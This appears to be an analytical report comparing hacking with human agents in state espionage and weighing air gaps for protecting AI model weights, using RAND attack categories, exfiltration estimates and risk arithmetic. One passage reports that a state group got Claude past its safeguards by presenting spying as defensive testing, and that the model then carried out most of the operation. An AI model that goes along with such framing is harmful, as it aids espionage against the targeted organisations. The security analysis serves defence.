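| Risk to people | Low for hackers at home, but Su, who travelled, got 46 months in prison | Four officers caught and expelled | Tolkachev executed | No known arrests |
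| Deniability | Fairly good: China still denies Salt Typhoon | Poor after capture: a taxi receipt led back to the GRU | Mixed: Xu's phones held evidence of his work, but Ding's link to the state remains unproved | Good until the NSA's own documents leaked |
| Lifespan | 393 days on average for BRICKSTORM | About five weeks in the Canadian network entered from Lausanne | Almost six and a half years from Tolkachev's first meeting to his arrest | Unknown, but possibly as long as the device stays in use |
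| Help in understanding the material | None: Su had to choose and translate the files | Only what people say near a microphone, as at OpenAI | High: Xu brought a page of questions for a GE engineer | None: the Syrian device only passed on data |

Costs are the hardest to compare, because the C-17 figure leaves out the hackers' salaries and Tolkachev's pay leaves out the cost of the officers who spent years arranging to meet him. Su's partners got far more material than Tolkachev did, got it much sooner, and stayed beyond the reach of arrest. Tolkachev took almost two years to get started, but he then spied for several times as long as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted.

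The choice also depends on what the service wants to know. Hackers can collect thousands of test reports, but a service that wants to know why the engineers abandoned a design may have to ask one of them.

### Why hackers do more of the collecting

Warner writes that technical collection, which includes intercepting signals as well as hacking, has "eclipsed" human spies. One reason is that hackers can reach many more targets. The CIA kept several officers in Moscow ready to meet a single agent, Tolkachev, whereas Chinese hackers entered at least 20,000 FortiGate firewalls within a few months.

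Hackers are also less likely than agents to be arrested. When a country catches a spy, Warner notes, it typically puts the spy on trial and expels the foreign case officers. When it finds an implant (hidden code in a computer), it removes the code, updates the system and perhaps complains. The hackers can try again with new code, but a service may need years to replace a good agent.

Agents have become harder to run in the countries that Western services most want to penetrate. Cunliffe (2021), in *Hard target espionage in the information era*, describes the obstacles now facing an officer who uses a false identity in Russia and China. Airport scanners can permanently tie the officer's face and fingerprints to one name. Border officials can also search for the officer's past online, and an identity with no online history looks fake.

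Stolen data can also expose intelligence officers. China stole American government personnel records, including about 1.1 million sets of fingerprints. The CIA kept its records separately, so its officers were not in the stolen files. But a diplomat's absence from those files could suggest that he or she worked for the CIA.

Surveillance cameras make it harder to meet agents unseen. China had about 170 million cameras by 2017, and a designer of one city's system told the BBC that it could trace a person's movements back a week. Meeting agents abroad is often impossible too. Russia, for example, restricts foreign travel for more than four million people in government, military and security jobs.

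*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) quotes the American columnist David Ignatius, who adds that security services can go back to old camera recordings. Even if no one follows an officer to a dead drop, a hiding place for passing material, cameras could record the officer leaving a package and an agent collecting it a week later. The security service could then connect the two visits. According to The Cipher Brief, Ignatius has also predicted that human spies in the field "will become rare".

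Recruitment is also harder where meetings are dangerous. Officers need more confidence in a possible recruit before they risk a meeting, because the person may be working for the other side, but the same danger prevents them from getting to know the person. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, calls this a "tradecraft paradox". The CIA's long refusal to meet Tolkachev fits this description.

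Most of this evidence concerns Western officers in Moscow and Beijing. A Chinese officer who wants to recruit an engineer in California faces less surveillance. In leaked advice cited by Cunliffe, the CIA judged that European border scanners posed a "minimal identity threat" to its officers, because governments used them mainly for immigration and policing. The Jiangsu bureau also brought some of its targets to China, where local surveillance was not a threat to it. Surveillance has therefore probably discouraged human spying by Western services more than by Chinese ones.

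### What hackers cannot collect

Cunliffe still considers agents essential, because the plans of leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are probably known to only a few people or locked in guarded vaults. The equivalent in technical espionage is the experience that engineers never write down. Cunliffe also reports that Russia allegedly keeps some of its most important secrets on paper to prevent a leak like Edward Snowden's.

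Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, goes further and argues in the agency's journal that AI will make human sources more valuable. The argument is about marginal value, meaning what one more source adds to what a service already has. As AI makes hacking and other technical collection cheap, more countries will be able to do it well, so excelling at it will give a country less of an advantage over its rivals. Good agents will remain scarce, so each one will add more. Mulligan's examples of what only agents could obtain include leaders' intentions and information on air-gapped systems.

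Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers who used statistics beat experienced judges of horses. Once every serious gambler had the same statistics, the statistics no longer gave anyone an edge, and judgement mattered again.

The comparison with gambling works better for rivalry between governments than for stolen technology. Gamblers compete for one pool of money, so a method everyone uses is worth little. But a country trying to build a jet engine benefits from stolen drawings even if other countries have them too, so cheap hacking remains valuable to it however many others can do it.

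Mulligan's argument also assumes that good hacking will become available to almost everyone. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) provides some support for this. According to the FBI, people with very little technical skill can use Artex, an AI hacking tool, to run complex attacks on many targets at once. But the tool typically uses known flaws that the victims have not fixed. Hiding inside a well-defended company for over a year, as the BRICKSTORM groups did, is much harder, so the best services probably still have an advantage in hacking for now.

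The article is also openly about what services ought to do, and it makes few claims about what they are doing now. It has no figures on what agents produce, and its author used to do the job it defends. Mulligan's reasoning could still be right, but it is a forecast, not evidence that services are recruiting more people.

Mulligan's argument does not contradict Ignatius. Mulligan accepts that the total supply of human intelligence could fall, and that intelligence collected by AI could be better overall. The few spies who remain could still become more valuable.

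### How the routes help each other

Many services do not have to choose, because each route can make the others more effective. Warner regards hacking and older forms of intelligence work as "mostly the same thing", since governments use them for the same purposes. The evidence that hackers and case officers get more done together comes from the ways they help each other, not from these shared purposes.

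Hacking can help case officers find people to recruit. Cunliffe writes that after someone published data stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, British intelligence searched the data for possible sources and checked whether its own staff were exposed. David Gioe, a scholar and former CIA officer whom Cunliffe cites, thinks social media and hacking have revolutionised how services find and assess recruits.

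During the Cold War, services used hidden microphones in a similar way, to learn about officials' debts, unhappy marriages and political doubts. But planting one usually required an insider, at least to warn when the official was out, and only a fraction of the CIA's bugs produced anything useful. Henry Crumpton, a former CIA officer, ran a risky bugging operation for six months and got nothing. Services can now get some of the same information from stolen data without anyone entering the building.

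Agents can also give hackers and eavesdroppers access. A former CIA officer quoted by Cunliffe recalled that the NSA suddenly lost millions of places where it could collect calls when telephone companies switched from microwave towers to fibre-optic cables. The officer said whole departments were set up to recruit telephone company employees abroad. This is a useful precedent for air gaps because the loss of a technical route increased the demand for people who could restore access.

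Russia has allegedly used an insider in the same way. A man whose employer provided IT services to the British consulate said that the FSB had forced him to create a backdoor into the visa network. An altered router can help both hackers and recruiters. The one in Syria gave the NSA access to other networks. It also revealed subscribers' locations, which could help a case officer find someone.

A service can also use one route to check another. Mulligan imagines a government that hides its real telephone calls among AI-generated fakes. If its officials make 100 calls a day worth hearing and it adds 1,000 fakes, an eavesdropper who picks a call at random will hear a real one about once in 11 tries. An agent in the ministry might know which calls took place but not what anyone said. The service would need the agent to identify the real calls and the interception to learn what they contained.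 A stolen document could also expose an agent who has been inventing reports.

When a service combines routes, a failure in one can also spread to another. The CIA built an online system for communicating with its agents, partly to avoid dangerous meetings. According to 2018 press reports cited by Cunliffe, Iran uncovered the system with the help of a double agent and simple Google searches. Iran and China reportedly arrested and executed many agents as a result, and some CIA officers went back to meeting agents in person and using radio.

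Hacking and agents can be either substitutes or complements. Economists call two things substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, and complements if they buy more. Hacking and agents are largely substitutes when the task is to copy files from a connected computer. Su's partners, for example, did not need an employee at Boeing to carry files out. They are complements when the files are isolated or hard to understand, because an agent can provide the access or explanation that hackers lack.

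The CIA, America's main human-intelligence agency, is investing in both hacking and agents. In 2026 it made offensive hacking a core part of its mission, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The change suggests the agency expects hacking to support its traditional work, though it may just want more hackers of its own.

### How AI makes hacking cheaper

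In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model, Claude, for spying. The group got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

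Attacks in 2026 needed even less human work. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises a report by the Israeli security company Dream on a July attack against Taiwan's government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves) mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan confirmed an attack by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. Lee also cites a Taiwanese company's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using freely available models to scout targets and write malware.

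Artex has spread this kind of automation widely. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for defensive work, and hackers soon adapted it. The FBI found that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

In November, hackers who probably used Artex were found to have breached the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies. The breach affected a system for analysing public information and did not put classified material at risk, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026). By early December, American officials thought hackers linked to China were most likely responsible, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

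Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, told Nextgov that attackers using Artex give up stealth and depth in exchange for speed. Amazon executives, however, said attackers could move quickly and still blend in, even when the tools left recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Being discovered the next day matters a great deal to a service that wants to watch a research programme for years, though it may not matter much to a thief who needs only a few hours.

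AI also finds new software flaws. The Straits Times reports that, according to American officials, some of these discoveries have required urgent fixes. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the NSA warned in December that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Defenders can use the same methods to find and fix flaws first. But a service that can easily find new flaws can replace any it loses, so it has less reason to save its zero-days for the most important targets.

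People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to an FBI notice summarised in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). But AI could take over much of the work Su Bin did, choosing and translating files, which would reduce the need for an expert in each operation. It is less likely to replace an engineer who remembers why a test failed when nobody recorded the reason.

### How AI changes work with agents

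AI makes some of a case officer's tasks easier and others more dangerous. Ignatius's recordings become much more useful to a security service when software can search them. Mulligan expects AI to recognise faces, detect unusual behaviour and control small drones that follow suspected officers around the clock. If an officer brushed past a stranger, the system could identify the stranger and follow them too.

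Such surveillance is limited because a dead drop can look like someone throwing away a paper cup. A security service can't investigate every piece of litter, but it can investigate every cup a known intelligence officer drops. Mulligan concludes that protecting officers' identities will matter even more. That also makes stolen personnel records more valuable to a service trying to catch spies.

AI can also help with recruitment. Cunliffe suggests that services could use machine learning to search stolen data for the most promising candidates. Mulligan proposes that officers ask a secure AI model how to approach a particular person, which subjects to avoid and what objections to expect. In some limited settings, AI models already persuade people about as well as humans do.

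Mulligan also expects employees of AI companies to have unusual motives. Many are uneasy about their work, and some care more about the dangers of AI than about which country leads. A case officer might therefore appeal to their wish to make AI safe. Mulligan is advising American case officers, but other services could use the same approach.

Services can also use AI to test whether a volunteer is genuine. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse elsewhere. If 100 people volunteered, only ten of them genuine, and the system judged 80 per cent of each group correctly, it would accept eight genuine volunteers and 18 false ones. It would also reject two genuine volunteers, so the CIA could still turn away a source like Tolkachev.

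AI will also help false volunteers. Someone with a plausible job title could use it to invent a career, forge documents and supply believable reports for months. Case officers would have to spend more time checking what their agents tell them, which could offset some of the time AI saves in recruitment.

The public evidence that AI has made hacking cheaper is much stronger than the evidence about its overall effect on running human agents, because the hacking campaigns have already happened, while Mulligan's account is mostly about what the technology makes possible.

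### Does cheaper hacking make isolation more valuable?

Isolation is worth more when the route it blocks would otherwise be more likely to succeed. If hacking and the other routes succeed or fail independently, the risk to a secret on a connected computer is:

*chance of theft = 1 − (1 − chance by hacking) × (1 − chance by other routes)*

Suppose hackers have a 20 per cent chance of stealing a secret in a given year, and the other routes together have a 10 per cent chance. The total risk is 28 per cent. An air gap that stopped all hacking would cut the risk by 18 percentage points, to 10 per cent. If AI raised the hackers' chance to 60 per cent, the total risk would be 64 per cent, and the same air gap would cut it by 54 points.

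These numbers are invented. A service would also respond to the air gap, perhaps by recruiting more of the owner's employees, as the CIA did at telephone companies. If that raised the chance of theft by other routes to 30 per cent, the air gap would still reduce the risk by 34 percentage points. Isolation would be worth more than before, but most of the remaining risk would come from insiders, so the owner would also have to spend more on monitoring them.

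AI could weaken the protection an air gap provides. Artex relies on outside AI models, according to Constantin, so it could not work as designed on an isolated network. But a service could build a small model into malware so that the malware could choose files without outside instructions. This would remove one of the main difficulties of stealing from an isolated computer, though the service would still have to get the files out. Isolated machines that have missed updates would also be vulnerable to AI tools, which exploit known flaws quickly.

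For many organisations, installing updates promptly would stop much of the low-effort hacking and cost far less than isolating their systems. An air gap makes more sense for secrets that a leading state wants badly enough to use new flaws and skilled hackers, such as the weights of advanced AI models. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that leading AI companies were at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its systems. If the assessment is right, a capable state may be able to steal from these companies by hacking alone, and isolation would force it to find an insider or another way in.

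## What an air gap would take from a state attacker targeting a training cluster

RAND (2024) grouped attackers against AI companies into five classes by their resources. An operation in the strongest class is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and with skills years ahead of published research in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations. Even the most capable states mount only a handful of these top-priority operations. An operation in the class below is comparable to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and leading states can run more than 100 of these standard operations a year. An air gap around a training cluster would hinder standard operations much more than top-priority ones.

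### The nine categories of attack

RAND sorted 38 ways of stealing model weights into nine categories. It did not assess how well each category would work against an air-gapped cluster, so the verdicts below are inferences from its descriptions. The precedents are RAND's examples, mostly from outside the AI industry.

| Category | Effect of an air gap on getting in | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Blocked from outside, unless someone carries the code in | Hackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of Kaspersky employees |
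| Stealing passwords and other credentials | Blocked from outside, because there is nowhere to log in | In 2015 hackers used stolen logins to take control of part of Ukraine's power grid |
| Undermining the access controls | Made harder, because the attacker must reach the system first | Hackers who got in through the software supplier SolarWinds forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
| Bypassing the main security system | Made harder for badly configured servers, untouched for spare copies kept elsewhere | In 2017 an employee dropped a USB stick holding Heathrow Airport's security plans in the street |
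| AI-specific attacks | Untouched if a copy of the model answers outsiders' questions | Researchers extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Untouched for eavesdropping and leaked signals | The CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine |
| Physical access | Untouched | Intruders posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank |
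| Supply chain | Made harder, because altered products still arrive but cannot call out | In 2024 a hidden backdoor came to light in a common Linux login tool |
| Human intelligence | Untouched | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade |

The air gap shuts out remote attackers in the first two categories, which cover most of the Chinese hacking through firewalls and VPN devices. But attackers combine methods, so a method from one category can make another usable again. For example, a bribed technician could type in a stolen password or plug in a drive carrying malicious code. The air gap still hinders attackers who get in another way, because they have to get the weights out of the building.

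RAND also asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These are some of the scores for the two strongest classes:

| Method | Standard state operation | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees, for example by phishing | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with equipment and services | 5 | 5 |
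| Bribery and persuasion | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job applicant | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |

For a standard operation, crossing an air gap scores three points lower than using a zero-day. For a top-priority operation, the difference is only one point, and bribery and planted applicants score as high as hacking. On these figures, an air gap would stop many routine state operations but would be a much smaller obstacle to the few top-priority ones.

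The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and RAND found that the experts disagreed more about strong attackers than weak ones. Most of the scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. A method counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a 5 for bribery does not mean that a bribed employee could steal them.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. Many American classified networks run automatic tests to see whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. RAND also warned that an attacker might deliberately break an important service, hoping that staff in a hurry would connect an outside device to repair it.

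### Later designs

Security Level 5, RAND's design for resisting the strongest attackers, keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. It also requires supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that developers could not protect an internet-connected model from such attackers.

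The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also proposes putting a developer's research network behind an air gap, with the weights in smaller enclaves inside it that run only approved code. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would keep the weights in even if the other defences failed. Data too large for that connection would have to travel between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites.

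This draft standard is mainly for companies whose AI models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would earn a growing share of its money from using its best model internally, so it would have less commercial reason to put the weights on connected computers. It would still need outside data, which could contain hidden attacks. The draft requires staff to hold and screen new data in a separate area, but acknowledges that no one can yet detect such attacks reliably.

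RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers finished models that people need to use. It proposes data centres with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction, and concludes that these centres can be built now with proven technology. Their software would be fixed and their connections limited, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency work rather than general use.

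In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo also treats isolation as one measure among many, calling for work on hardware, software, staff and buildings together. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Official guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft recommends several layers of security to protect training data, "sometimes" including an air gap.

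### Four terabytes or a page of notes

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up 2 bytes. The weights then fill 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. Over a hidden radio link that carries 1,000 bits a second, copying them would take about 1,000 years:

*32,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 32 billion seconds ≈ 1,014 years*

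The table compares this with other ways out, and with a page of notes that fills 3,000 bytes.

| Way out | Assumed speed | Time for the weights | Time for the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound picked up by a smartwatch | 50 bits a second | About 20,000 years | 8 minutes |
| Hidden radio signal | 1,000 bits a second | About 1,000 years | 24 seconds |
| Internet connection | 100 megabits a second | 3.7 days | Under a second |
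| Portable drive plugged into the computer | 1 gigabyte a second | Just over an hour | Under a second |

Thieves could shorten these times by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller, which would cut the 1,000 years to between 10 and 63. An insider would not need to compress the weights, because 4 terabytes fit on a portable drive.

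Slow leaks therefore matter little for the weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which is about monitoring data centres whose operators may be hostile, argues that tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits a second makes the defences far cheaper. But at 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, although the thief would still need the encrypted file. RAND thought attackers could use side channels effectively to steal such keys, even though many people consider it infeasible to copy the weights that way.

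Because the weights are so large, a developer could also get part of an air gap's benefit by limiting how much data leaves a connected cluster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used. Ten gigabytes is one four-hundredth of the example model, or a quarter of it after 100-fold compression. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would work well without hindering legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. A limit would also leave the cluster open to malicious code from outside, and neither a limit nor an air gap would stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

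A person can memorize some of the most important methods for building a model, so an air gap protects them far less than it protects the weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat to such methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival with its own chips and engineers can use a stolen method in every model it trains later, so a method may be worth more to it than a set of weights.

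### If the attacker switches routes

The calculation that set hacking against all other routes together can also treat the four routes separately. Suppose a service has a 0.6 chance of stealing the weights by remote intrusion, 0.2 through a human source, and 0.1 each through close access and altered equipment. If the routes succeed or fail independently, then:

*chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.74*

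The table shows how this total changes with an air gap that stops all remote intrusion, and with staff vetting, searches and equipment checks that halve the chances of the other three routes.

| Situation | Remote intrusion | Human source | Close access | Altered equipment | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cluster | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Air gap, attacker does not adapt | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35% |
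| Air gap, attacker doubles the other chances | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 62% |
| Connected cluster with extra controls | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 68% |
| Air gap with extra controls, attacker doubles the other chances | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35% |

If the service does not adapt, the air gap cuts the risk by more than half. If the service doubles its chances of success by the other routes, the air gap lowers the risk by only 12 percentage points. To bring the risk back to 74 per cent, the service would have to multiply those chances by about 2.6.

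On a connected cluster, the extra controls lower the risk only from 74 to 68 per cent, because hacking remains the main danger. Behind an air gap, against a service that has doubled its chances of succeeding by other means, they lower it from 62 to 35 per cent, a drop about four times as large in percentage points.

All these inputs are assumptions. No public data shows how often any route succeeds against an AI company, and RAND's scores are not probabilities. The doubling is arbitrary, since a service can hire more case officers but cannot increase the number of employees who have access to the weights. Setting remote intrusion to zero overstates the air gap's benefit, because malware has crossed air gaps on USB drives. If hackers still had a 0.1 chance of success, the 62 per cent would rise to 65.

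The totals also assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt this. One alert security team may be watching for all four kinds of attack, in which case the routes would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the harder routes would succeed only when the easiest one did too. The total chance of success would then equal that of the easiest route, which is 60 per cent for the connected cluster, 20 per cent behind an air gap and 40 per cent after the doubling. Routes can also depend on each other. For example, the malware that an employee planted at Safran relied on outside hackers to control it.

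### The case for isolation

Remote hacking is the easiest method to repeat and to deny, and no service could recruit engineers as fast as Chinese hackers have broken into firewalls. To reach an isolated cluster, a service would usually need to send someone near it or get help from someone who works there or supplies it. The service would have to start again at each company, and any of those people could be arrested or could cooperate with the authorities, as the GE engineer David Zheng did. A captured team can also expose earlier operations, as the GRU team caught in The Hague did.

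An air gap also simplifies the defenders' job, because they can concentrate on a limited number of people, deliveries and drives instead of searching for an intruder among millions of ordinary network connections.

RAND's scores support this argument for standard operations, the most common kind. If only a top-priority operation had a good chance of success, a state might have to spend up to 100 times as much on each target. Even a rich state could not do that for every AI company at once.

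### The case that isolation alone buys little

The opposing argument is that a state determined to get the weights will not depend on hacking. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the top services combine hackers with saboteurs, surveillance specialists and human agents in operations that last for years. If such a service planned from the start to use an insider, an air gap would remove little that it relied on.

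RAND also thinks recruiting people is less dangerous for an intelligence service than outsiders imagine. A recruiter can pretend to work for someone else, using a story chosen to suit the employee. If a building is easy to break into, a service can anonymously hire local criminals to do it, at almost no risk to itself. It can also train agents years in advance and have them apply for jobs once it has chosen a company.

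If a company pays for an air gap but neglects vetting, a state attacker may steal its secrets through insiders instead. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Thiergart and colleagues want two people present in the most sensitive areas and five levels of staff vetting, but are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

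### Where the two sides differ on fact

Both sides can accept that an air gap stops thieves copying the weights over the internet, and that it needs other controls around it. They disagree about how much a service can improve its chances with other methods once hacking fails. In the example, that decides whether the risk is 35 or 62 per cent. The GRU changed methods when it was blocked, so switching is a real possibility, but the CIA's long delay in meeting Tolkachev suggests it can be slow.

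The number of employees with access to the weights matters a great deal, because an intelligence service can recruit only from that group. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Such a cut would leave a recruiter with few people to approach and make it easier for the company to watch them all.

The two sides also disagree about how much a failed approach harms the service. Xu Yanjun was imprisoned, but the four GRU officers were allowed to return home. Operations that use hired criminals or a false identity are less likely to be publicly identified as state espionage. The known cases therefore probably overstate the danger to the services' own officers, but nobody knows by how much.

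Another disagreement is about how well air gaps work in practice. RAND's expert did not break down the 300 unintended communications a year. They could all be harmless, such as update requests from a misconfigured computer, or some could be connections through which an attacker could have sent out data. An AI company with less experience of isolation might have more unintended communications.

The value of an air gap depends on how badly states want the weights. A state that sees the weights as one target among many will mostly use standard operations, which an air gap severely hinders. If it makes them a top priority, the scores for bribery and planted applicants all rise to 5. RAND's experts disagreed widely even on whether defence against such an operation is possible. Some thought the measures in the third of its five security levels would stop any attacker, while others claimed that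 no system could seriously obstruct one. States' priorities may also change as models improve, because the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself would be worth far more to a rival than those of a chatbot.
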